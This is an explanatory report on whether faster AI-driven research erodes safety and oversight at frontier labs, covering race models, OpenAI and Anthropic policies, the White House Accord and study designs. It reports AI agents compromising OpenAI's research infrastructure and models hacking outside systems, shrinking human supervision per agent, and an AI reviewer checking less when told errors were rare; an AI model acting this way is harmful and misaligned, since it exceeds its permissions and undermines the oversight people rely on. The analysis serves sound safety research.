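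## Frontier AI developers: faster research, better safety methods and the pace of release

The companies that build the most capable AI models have rivals that could release first, which gives them more reason than a breast screening program has to use any productivity gain to move faster.

Trammell considers a single developer, which weighs the benefits of a more capable system against its danger. A developer with competitors must also consider that whoever releases a better model first may take customers and investors from the others. And if a disaster would hurt everyone, a company that holds back still faces the danger its rivals create.

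### Spending a safety breakthrough on performance

Robert Trager and four colleagues modeled this kind of competition in 2022. Modeling Cooperation, a group that turned their model into a web app, introduces it with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and tell every company about it, but a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

In the model, each company faces a tradeoff between safety and performance, and a safety breakthrough improves its options. For example, a company might offer its current system with a 1 percent chance of disaster instead of 2 percent, or a more capable system with the same 2 percent chance. If its rivals choose the more capable system, a company that chose the safer one may lose the competition.

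Competition can therefore cancel the whole benefit of a breakthrough. In the model, a breakthrough can also backfire, but only if it works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination highly unlikely in practice.

As with Trammell's ceiling on use, safety research always reduces risk in the model if companies have already pushed performance to the point where going further would be prohibitively expensive. If companies are fairly careful and stop well short of that point, only a large safety improvement is sure to reduce risk. The model leaves out the possibility that a safety method encourages companies to develop technology that makes higher performance affordable, in which case they would offset some of the safety gain by raising performance.

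*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines when compensation reduces the benefit of a safety improvement and when it reverses it. In the model, two rival states each decide in every period whether to wait and learn more about a technology or use it immediately. A state that uses it can choose a more capable version, which improves its chances in the race but raises the risk of a disaster for both sides.

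Whether safety improvements reduce the total risk depends on enmity, meaning how much each state fears the other's victory. Bitter enemies tend to use the most dangerous version already, so making it safer reduces the total risk. States on better terms may have avoided that version, and a modest safety improvement can tempt them to use it, which may raise the total risk. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements only reduce risk, and rivals with more enmity reach that point sooner.

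Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be less dangerous than one with a moderate gap. A state that is far behind may give up, but one that is somewhat behind and fears its rival may take a reckless gamble. In that case, catching up lowers the risk.

### Cheaper compute and more competitors

The models so far make safety cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, instead asked what happens when developers can buy more computing power, or compute, for the same money. Each developer divides its compute between performance and safety:

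*performance = B × (compute for performance)^β*

*safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ*

Safety here means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so a value of 9 is a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B are constants, α and β measure how well each kind of work scales with compute, and θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance improves.

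If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety is multiplied by 2 to the power of (α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the developer starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 0.5, doubling everything raises that chance to 91.5 percent. If θ is 1.5, the chance falls to 88.3 percent, even though the developer uses twice as much compute for safety.

Developers in a race can also change how they divide their compute. Jensen and colleagues found that for two identical developers, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β. AI that speeds up every kind of research should have a similar effect to cheaper compute, so the same condition would apply. Whether it holds is unclear, because there is much less evidence on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

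In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the winner is free to be careful. But a small subsidy may do harm, and helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes everyone less safe.

A 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn predicts that as more firms enter the AI race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Firms may keep racing even when they expect advanced AI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether they took part or not.

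When only a few AI developers are competing, those that get more resources may spend more on safety as well as on capability. This suggests that the same AI-driven research gain could improve safety in an industry with two developers but reduce it in one with ten.

### Gan's scenario of three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) assigned numbers to a hypothetical race between three AI companies. The numbers are inputs, and Gan does not present them as forecasts or as estimates of any real company's risk.

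The AI race covers a dangerous period that begins when a model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, going through this period at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI.

Each lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge grows with time, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. A lab that moves slowly therefore reaches each dangerous stage better prepared.

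In Gan's model, labs compete for a prize worth half of the industry's total value, and a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Because Gan chose that factor to make racing labs want to put exactly 50 percent of their compute into research, the model can't predict how fast real labs will race.

The model can show why a lab would refuse to wait. Delaying by a month reduces a lab's expected payoff by 0.25 percent because the payoff comes later, and by another 2.5 percent because the lab is less likely to win the prize. The delay also makes a catastrophe less likely, but only by a third as much as if all three labs waited. A lab will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the accumulated hazard by at least about 8.3 percent, which is three times the 2.75 percent the lab loses by waiting.

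If a rule slows all three labs equally, each lab's odds of winning stay the same. The only loss from waiting is then the 0.25 percent, so a delay is worthwhile even if it reduces the hazard by one thirty-third as much.

The table compares several policies in the scenario.

| Policy | Safety share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 5% | 75.0% |
| Race with more safety work | 10% | 67.5% |
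| Race with much more safety work | 25% | 53.6% |
| Common limit on research, at most 12 months' delay | 5% | 47% |
| Common limit on research, any delay | 5% | 5.8% |
| Common limit on research, any delay, with much more safety work | 25% | 4.1% |

A common limit seems far more effective than a larger safety share, but the lowest risk figures require an extreme slowdown. To reach them at the usual safety share, labs would have to cut capability research from 50 percent of their compute to 0.06 percent and take 69 months instead of 18. If a rule could delay them by no more than a year, the risk would fall only to 47 percent, not far below the risk with a 25 percent safety share and no limit.

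The racing labs also respond to better protection by speeding up research, which cancels a substantial part of the safety gain, but far from all of it. When Gan raises their safety share to 25 percent, they increase capability research to 75 percent of their compute and leave none for customers. Gan's formulas imply that the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if the labs had kept research at 50 percent, so speeding up cancels roughly a quarter of the gain. If safety research instead becomes more productive, the labs lose 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

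If the danger at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common limit reduces it to 3.8 percent, so the potential gain is much smaller. Gan's results also depend on safety knowledge growing over time. Without that growth, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow development.

The model leaves out labs' revenue from customers, and Gan sets the safety share instead of letting labs choose it. The model can therefore show what would follow if a lab spent a research gain on safety, but not whether the lab would do so.

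### How people behave in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), reports an experiment in which participants played a simple race game in pairs, choosing "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but each Unsafe choice added to their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

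The experiment set the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants often chose Unsafe even at 90 percent.

This is also a small test of risk compensation. People did not take more risks when the maximum risk was cut from 90 to 60 percent, which is a large safety improvement. They may have taken more when it was cut to 10 percent, but that difference was not statistically significant after the first round.

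The opponent's last move seemed to matter more. In an unplanned analysis of 338 participants, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players were also less likely to choose Unsafe when they were ahead, but only if both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper's title implies.

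The experiment also left out a central feature of the race models, the risk that one player's unsafe choice poses to others. A company that can impose part of the damage on outsiders has less reason to be careful than these participants, who put only themselves at risk by choosing Unsafe.

### What OpenAI discloses about faster research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labor in mid-August. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. Experiments per active researcher were also at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly too.

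Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each human workday. But OpenAI counted the hours the agents ran, and an agent may produce more or less in an hour than a researcher does.

The same ratio limits human oversight. Even if researchers did nothing but supervise agents, each eight-hour agent workday could get at most 2.6 hours of human attention, down from more than eight in May. Unless researchers use fewer agents, they have to leave each one unsupervised for longer, however reliable they think it is.

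Researchers still step in often. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents have improved since. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026), which covers OpenAI's November follow-up, reports that agents finished 35 percent of tasks of this length without help in October, up from 13 percent in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the figure rose from 23 to 46 percent.

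Fewer interventions could mean that agents need less help or that people check them less. OpenAI's success rates are some evidence for the first explanation, although an AI classifier produced the figures in the September report.

Agents did best at monitoring training runs, which is a kind of checking. They succeeded 79 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring may catch a crash, a bug or unsafe behavior, so only part of it is safety work. Still, AI seems to reduce the work needed for some kinds of checking sooner than for some kinds of production.

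### Why the split between safety and capability is hard to report

The most useful number for this question would be the share of staff, compute and AI labor that a developer devotes to safety, measured before and after research got faster. OpenAI's September report does not give that share. It sorts agents' work into phases such as designing, building and analyzing, and use grew in every phase between January and August. Fixing a broken experiment counts toward the same phase whether the experiment was about safety or about making a model more capable.

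Gan's 5 percent safety share is an assumption, so it can't fill the gap.

Even a developer that wanted to publish the split would have trouble defining it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of language models' scores on safety tests with a single score for general capability, and found that many of the safety tests mostly measured capability. The correlation was 79 percent for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences, compared with an average of 68 percent between two different capability tests.

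A company could therefore train a larger model, see its "safety" scores rise and count the work as safety research. It could also undercount its safety work, because a more capable model may cause fewer accidents, so some work filed under capability does make the product safer. A published safety share would mean little unless the company explained which projects it had counted.

Anthropic's plans avoid this problem by setting goals for results. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a goal called "eyes on everything", under which the company would log all critical AI development activities and use AI to check the logs for problems. This is in effect a target of 100 percent automated coverage, but it would not determine how much human attention each activity gets.

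OpenAI says it expanded its monitoring coverage in the summer of 2026, but its September report does not give the share of agents' activity it monitored before or after.

### Where restricted compute went

In July 2026, OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with more restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, on its latest models intended for release. Most of the compute that OpenAI's Astra models used in reinforcement learning experiments between July 20 and August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements.

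On August 7, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run Astra because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, Astra's use of computer chips in the training work OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2 percent. Use by other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

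This is a rare measurement of what a frontier developer does with freed capacity. A safety restriction, not a productivity gain, freed the chips, and almost all of them went straight to other work. OpenAI reports only which models used the chips, so some of that work may have been safety research. One week is also too short to show a lasting pattern, but OpenAI expects compute to move to other uses whenever new controls appear.

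Trammell and his reader also disagreed about whether developers hold back. In this episode, OpenAI did restrict a model because of a specific danger, so there was at least some restraint that a new safeguard could weaken. Some of the paused training then resumed under stronger controls. In Trammell's terms, this looks like compensation, because the controls allowed work that OpenAI had considered too risky without them. The work may still have been much safer than it was before July.

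OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after it found the early evidence. It was the first model the company had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Kahn. Some of OpenAI's testing came before those four weeks, so they don't measure its total testing time. Days are also a poor measure of testing if AI can run many more tests per day. A developer could shorten its testing period and still test each model more thoroughly, or keep the period constant while each model gets harder to test.

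In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI showed restraint mainly after an incident, as drift models would predict.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause commitment

As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

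That promise tied capability to safety, so a better safety method would have allowed Anthropic to build a more capable model sooner. The policy built in this compensation but also limited it, because the risk from Anthropic's models was supposed to stay at an acceptable level.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the unilateral commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

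The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some commitments apply only if Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic also sets safety goals in a public roadmap. It does not treat these goals as hard commitments but promises to grade itself on them. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and aims to have outside experts review these reports. By May 26, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

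The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw a broken promise, and that some now considered safety commitments by any lab worthless. Many also expected the company to keep making some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

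The race models support part of Anthropic's argument. In Gan's scenario, if only one of the three labs slows to the pace of a common limit, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point drop is about a quarter of the reduction the limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

But it does fall, and neither Gan's scenario nor the Chicago model supports the stronger claim that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe. In the Chicago model, a credible promise to move carefully leads competitors to slow down too, and can leave every firm better off. Anthropic could reply that Gan gives all three labs the same safety share, so the scenario can't show what happens when the most careful lab pauses.

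The disagreement is partly about whether rivals would respond. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small amount of restraint only if the prize is large compared with what each lab would earn anyway. Otherwise, they speed up. A promise of restraint also influences rivals only if they believe it, and a developer that has withdrawn one promise will find it harder to convince them of the next.

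### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement calls for four layers of oversight at each company: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

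Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, although its text allows for laws later. Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start."

If the companies follow the accord, they will probably do more oversight in total. Whether each model gets more depends on how many models they release and how quickly, and Gan points out that the accord doesn't address speed. The accord also sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. In Gan's model, each lab would have as much reason to race as before, so the audits could reduce risk only by leading to more or better safety work.

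This is a fair reading of the incentives, but Gan's model does not include auditors. An outside evaluator who finds a serious problem might delay a release even though no rule requires it. That would depend on who chooses the evaluator and whether the board listens. An agreement among six companies could also weaken the excuse that competitors are doing less, if each company can see what the others do.

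Another set of voluntary arrangements between the government and AI companies came out of a White House meeting in August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the rules were not public, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much testing they require.

### Can AI speed up safety research as well?

Developers argue that faster AI research can also make AI safer. OpenAI says that an automated researcher could work on safety as well as capability, and that more capable systems could help protect critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers the need to build such defenses the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

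Pachocki does not think this justifies moving at full speed. According to Kahn, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved its safety problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted companies' own safety policies to become mandatory, with outside enforcement. OpenAI also concedes that it can't assume safety research will keep pace.

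The September report shows that agents can help with research, but not how much they help with safety research, because its success rates and experiment counts combine safety research with other research. OpenAI devoted compute to testing Astra's safeguards after an incident, but this does not show that AI made the safety work faster.

Gan's scenario largely rules out the developers' argument by assuming that AI makes capability research ten times as productive by the end of the dangerous period but leaves safety research as productive as it was at the start. If safety research sped up too, labs would learn more in the same number of months, and racing would be less dangerous than the table shows. When Gan makes safety research twice as productive throughout, the risk from racing falls from 75 to 44 percent, even though the labs respond by moving faster.

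That is a large improvement, but it leaves a much greater risk than a strict common limit. The improvement also depends on safety research becoming more productive early enough. In the scenario, three quarters of the risk at full speed falls in the last three months, so a safety method that arrives with the most capable models would come too late to prevent much of it.

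## How a study could detect the effect in AI deployment

Most of the evidence on where AI's productivity gains go comes from studies designed to answer other questions. The scribe studies counted extra visits but not repeat checks of notes, and the study of 802 developers had no records of incidents. A study designed for this question would track output, checking and errors in the same teams. Its researchers would also decide beforehand which results would count against their theory.

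### Hypotheses and refuting results

Someone who expects AI gains to come at the expense of oversight could be making any of four claims.

| Hypothesis | Supporting result | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads people to check each change less | Review time per change and the share of seeded errors caught both fall, among changes of similar risk | Both hold steady or rise |
| AI leads to more escaped errors in total | Escaped errors per month rise more than in teams without AI | They rise no more, even though output grows |
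| People check less because they feel protected | Reviewers who expect an automated checker to help them catch fewer errors themselves | They catch the same share whatever they expect |
| Managers knowingly accept more risk | Managers raise the number of incidents they call acceptable | The number stays the same while incidents exceed it |

In the last case, the refuting result would point to drift instead.

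A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't refute the hypothesis by itself, because a small study can miss a large effect. Researchers should decide in advance how big a change would matter, say a 10 percent fall in review time, and call the hypothesis refuted only if the confidence interval excludes a change of that size. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an informative null result of this kind. In the study, 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed code randomly labeled as written with or without AI. The label barely changed how competent they thought the author was, and the confidence interval ruled out a penalty for AI use as large as the one an earlier study had found at a Chinese technology company.

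Review time can also fall a long way without more errors escaping per change. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to minimize total time, including the time somebody later spends on errors that escape:

*best checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ q₀)*

Here q is the share of drafts with an error, and κ is the average time it takes to find an error in a draft that has one. Checking isn't worth the time when q is below q₀, which equals κ divided by the difference between the cost of an escaped error and the cost of repairing one that the worker catches.

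Suppose κ is 5 minutes, an escaped error is as bad as losing 600 minutes, and a repair takes 10. Then q₀ is 0.85 percent. If the AI's error rate falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, the best checking time falls from about 12 minutes to 4, and 0.85 percent of drafts reach users with an error in both cases. The worker has used the whole improvement to work faster, which is risk compensation of 100 percent, without being careless. A study that recorded only review time would show a steep decline but not whether it did any harm.

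### What to measure

Researchers should measure output by at least the number of changes and their size, because a team can raise the number by splitting its work into smaller pieces. They should also sort changes by risk before they know how anyone reviewed them. They should record human and automated oversight separately, including how many minutes a person spent on each change and which automated checks ran on it.

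Depth of review is harder to measure, since comment counts are an imperfect sign of care. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain its design and behavior without help from AI. Under their proposal, a failed audit would halt the work until somebody understands it. Researchers could also use the grades to see whether understanding declines after a company adopts AI. Seeded errors are the most direct measure, because they show what reviewers catch.

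To count escaped errors, Lijo recommends that auditors check finished work from both groups without knowing which group used AI. The study can then report the minutes saved and the extra errors per task, and divide the first by the second to get a break-even point. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each escaped error leads to less than 600 minutes of lost time. Lijo applied this to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly. One group saved 11.5 minutes each but was wrong 24.5 percentage points more often, so AI was worth using only if someone could undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

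These figures are per task, so researchers also have to multiply by output to see whether the total number of escaped errors has risen.

Managers' tolerance for risk is the easiest item to forget, because nobody can measure it after the fact. Before the rollout, managers should write down how many incidents of each severity they would accept in a quarter, and how long they would delay a release to avoid one. A year later, researchers would ask again without showing them their old answers, then reveal the actual count. If the count surprises a manager, they probably didn't choose to accept that many incidents.

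### Comparing teams that adopt at different times

If teams get an AI tool in different months, researchers can use a staggered difference-in-differences design. The basic equation is

*yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β × AIᵢₜ + εᵢₜ*

where *y* is the logarithm of an outcome, such as review minutes per change, for team *i* in month *t*. The term α captures whatever is permanently different about a team, δ captures whatever affects every team in the same month, and ε is the remaining noise. AI equals 1 once the team has the tool and 0 before. The coefficient β is then the average change after adoption, beyond the change among teams whose access stayed the same. Escaped errors need a version for counts, since some months will have none and zero has no logarithm.

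Researchers should estimate the equation separately for output and for total human review. Review per change is total review divided by output, so its β equals the β for total review minus the β for output. If AI multiplies output by 1.5 and total review by 1.2, review per change falls by 20 percent.

As in the 802-developer study, the estimate is valid only if adopters would have followed the same path as the other teams without the tool. Even a flat trend before adoption doesn't rule out that a team changed how it works in the same month it got the tool. If adopters send their extra changes to reviewers on other teams, those reviewers also have less time for each change, and the comparison understates the effect. The study should therefore compare groups that review their own work.

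The standard regression can also mislead when the effect grows over time, because it uses early adopters as a comparison for late ones. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) instead measures each group's change since just before it adopted, subtracts a comparison group's change over the same period, and averages the results. In the 802-developer study, He and colleagues estimated that output rose by an average of 22 percent, using the standard regression with month effects. Two newer methods gave 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think the newer methods understate an effect that grows with use.

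Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, re-estimated 355 results from 40 papers using two newer difference-in-differences methods. One method reversed the sign in 25 percent of comparisons and the other in 18 percent. Some of the disagreement came from studies in which every unit eventually got the treatment, as will often happen in AI studies. At the health network that Aslim and colleagues studied, for example, nearly all eligible physicians had used the AI scribe within 14 months.

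A company can avoid much of this trouble by randomizing the order in which teams get the tool and leaving a few teams until last. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that with random adoption dates, even the standard method gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average effect. Not announcing the exact dates in advance also helps. The physicians in Aslim's study didn't know exactly when they would get access, so they had little reason to change their habits early.

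### Randomizing AI access and review time

A staggered rollout can show that checking fell, but not whether a lack of time was the reason. To find out, a company could randomly give half of its teams AI and, independently, give half of them protected review time that nobody may use for writing code. The equation for this two-by-two trial is

*y = b₀ + b₁ × AI + b₂ × protected + b₃ × (AI × protected) + error*

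Each variable equals 1 for teams that have that feature and 0 for the rest. The interaction coefficient, b₃, measures how much protected time changes the effect of AI. The table uses invented figures for the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch.

| | Ordinary schedule | Protected review time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 80% |
| AI | 70% | 80% |

Here b₁ is −10 percentage points, b₂ is zero and b₃ is +10 points. AI lowers the catch rate only where reviewers have no protected time, so time pressure explains the whole loss. If b₃ were close to zero even though reviewers used their protected time, something other than time pressure would be causing the loss. For instance, AI-written code might be harder to read, or reviewers might trust it too much.

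The protected time has to grow with output. Twenty protected hours a week would give the team with 80 changes only 15 minutes for each, the same as it had with no protected time.

Researchers design many two-by-two trials on the assumption that the two treatments don't interact. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets them test both treatments with about as many participants as a trial of one treatment would need. The ISIS-2 trial tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug this way in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. A trial of review time can't assume there is no interaction, because it needs to estimate the interaction.

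Detecting an interaction can require a very large sample. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of a main effect (the average effect of one treatment). If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many participants. A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives a total of 664 participants for an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations and 10,624 for one of 0.15. The example above is favorable because its interaction is twice the average effect of AI.

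It may also be hard to find people who will work without AI. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, paid developers $50 an hour to do their own tasks, with each task randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR also had trouble measuring hours when developers ran several agents at once.

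A company where everyone already uses AI could randomize only the protected time. It would learn whether more time leads reviewers to catch more errors, but not whether AI had caused the shortage of time.

### Separating what a safety tool does from what staff believe about it

Detecting risk compensation requires a different trial from an ordinary randomized rollout of a safety tool, which measures only the combined result of what the tool stops and how people respond to it.

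In drug trials, patients who expect to get the drug may behave differently. *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects* (Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues, 2015) proposes a solution. Researchers randomly assign each patient a high or low chance of getting the drug, truthfully tell the patient that chance, and then decide by lot who gets it. Patients' expectations of getting the drug therefore vary separately from whether they get it.

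Researchers could run an automated code checker on 80 percent of some teams' changes and 20 percent of other teams' changes, and tell each team its actual rate. The checker would hold back its findings until the human reviewer had decided, so that reviewers couldn't tell whether it was running on a given change.

Suppose 5 percent of changes are faulty. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the faults when they expect little help and 70 percent when they expect a lot, and the checker stops half of what they miss. The table shows escaped errors per 1,000 changes.

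| | Reviewers expect little help | Reviewers expect a lot of help |
|---|---|---|
| Checker off | 10 | 15 |
| Checker on | 5 | 7.5 |

The checker halves escaped errors in both columns. A standard blind trial, where everyone has the same expectation, would measure that benefit but not the compensation. The top row shows the effect of belief alone, which is five more escaped errors. In ordinary use, a company would go from the top left cell to the bottom right one, and escaped errors would fall from 10 to 7.5 instead of to 5, because compensation would cancel half of the benefit.

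Researchers should hide the checker's findings from reviewers at first. In a controlled experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who started from an automated review found hardly any planted errors beyond those it listed. Researchers should also ask reviewers afterward how much help they had expected. Butler and colleagues did not ask their participants whether they had noticed the AI label, so they couldn't tell how consistently people had seen it.

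This design's main weakness is that a notice may affect people less than months of experience with a tool. It can also miss changes in managers' behavior, since they might bring releases forward because they feel safer. To detect this, researchers would have to randomize whole teams, inform their managers as well and record release dates.

Lijo tested whether an AI reviewer checks less when told that errors are rare. The reviewer checked short financial briefs that another AI had supposedly drafted, and could look up as many as nine figures in company filings. In one group, 30 percent of the briefs contained an error, but the reviewer's instructions put the rate at 3 percent. It looked up about seven fewer figures than when it was given the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed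 it, so the false rate led to missed errors only by reducing how much the reviewer checked. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. The experiment covered one model and 40 briefs per group, and it isn't evidence about people. But it matters for companies that rely on automated review, because an AI reviewer can apparently also respond to a lower stated risk by checking less.

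### Workload caps and stepwise increases

When an organization introduces a workload cap, researchers can compare the months before and after it:

*y = a + b₁ × (months before the cap) + b₂ × (1 after the cap, otherwise 0) + b₃ × (months since the cap)*

The coefficient b₂ is the immediate jump, and b₃ minus b₁ is the change in trend. *From Conversation to Contribution* used this form of equation to study open-source projects that adopted coding agents. If reviewers start to catch more seeded errors as soon as the cap takes effect, their workload was probably limiting how many they caught. If the catch rate doesn't change, either the cap was too loose or reviewers used the spare time for something else.

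The comparison fails if something else changed in the same month, which is likely because organizations tend to introduce caps after a bad quarter. Errors would probably have fallen from an unusual peak anyway, and managers may have hired more reviewers at the same time. Work can also move to a team without a cap. Tracking a similar uncapped team helps with the first two problems, but only if that team doesn't receive the extra work.

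Researchers can also raise the workload in steps to find the pace at which accuracy begins to fall, as in the studies that asked Pap test technicians to speed up. Those technicians all went from slow to fast, so fatigue or a change in the mix of slides could be mistaken for an effect of speed. A better study would randomize the order of the paces, return to the normal pace at the end, and stop if the catch rate fell below an agreed limit. It would still show only what happens at a given pace, not whether an organization would choose that pace.

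### How large the study must be

Suppose AI reduces reviewers' catch rate from 80 to 70 percent. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and 5 percent significance, meaning a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of observations in each group is then

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With seeded errors, the rates are 80 and 70 percent. With ordinary errors, researchers see only the ones that escape. If 5 percent of changes are faulty, escaped errors rise from 1.0 to 1.5 percent of all changes.

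| What researchers count | Before | After | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 80% | 70% | 290 seeded errors |
| Escaped errors, if all come to light | 1.0% | 1.5% | 7,700 changes |
| Escaped errors, if half come to light | 0.5% | 0.75% | 15,600 changes |

Seeding shrinks the study slightly less than you might expect from these numbers. If researchers seed an error in one change in 20, they still need 5,800 changes to place 290 errors. The greater advantage is that they know where every seeded error is and don't have to wait for users to find it.

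All these numbers assume that reviews are independent, but reviewers on the same team share deadlines, habits and a manager. Another review from the same team therefore adds less information than one from a new team. The sample has to grow by a factor of

*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

where *m* is the number of observations per team and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between teams. Suppose teams' true catch rates have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, which makes ρ about 0.05 for seeded errors. With 29 seeded errors per team, the factor is 2.4, so each group needs about 700 seeded errors from 24 teams.

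For ordinary escaped errors, the same differences between teams give a ρ of only about 0.002, but each team contributes many more changes. With 770 changes per team, the factor is about 2.5, and each group needs roughly 20,000 changes from 26 teams. Seeding more errors in each team reduces the number of teams needed, but even with unlimited seeded errors, each group would need about 15 teams. Few companies have that many comparable teams, so several may have to pool their data.

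Ignoring this problem makes results look more certain than they are. In a simulation by Lijo with 16 workers doing 15 tasks each, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 88 percent of the time. In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result*, Kwon (2026) describes losing a finding after correcting for this problem. The study compared AI review systems on planted errors in eight cases. A sign test, which counts how many cases favor each system, could reach significance only if the systems differed in at least six cases and all the differences favored the same system.

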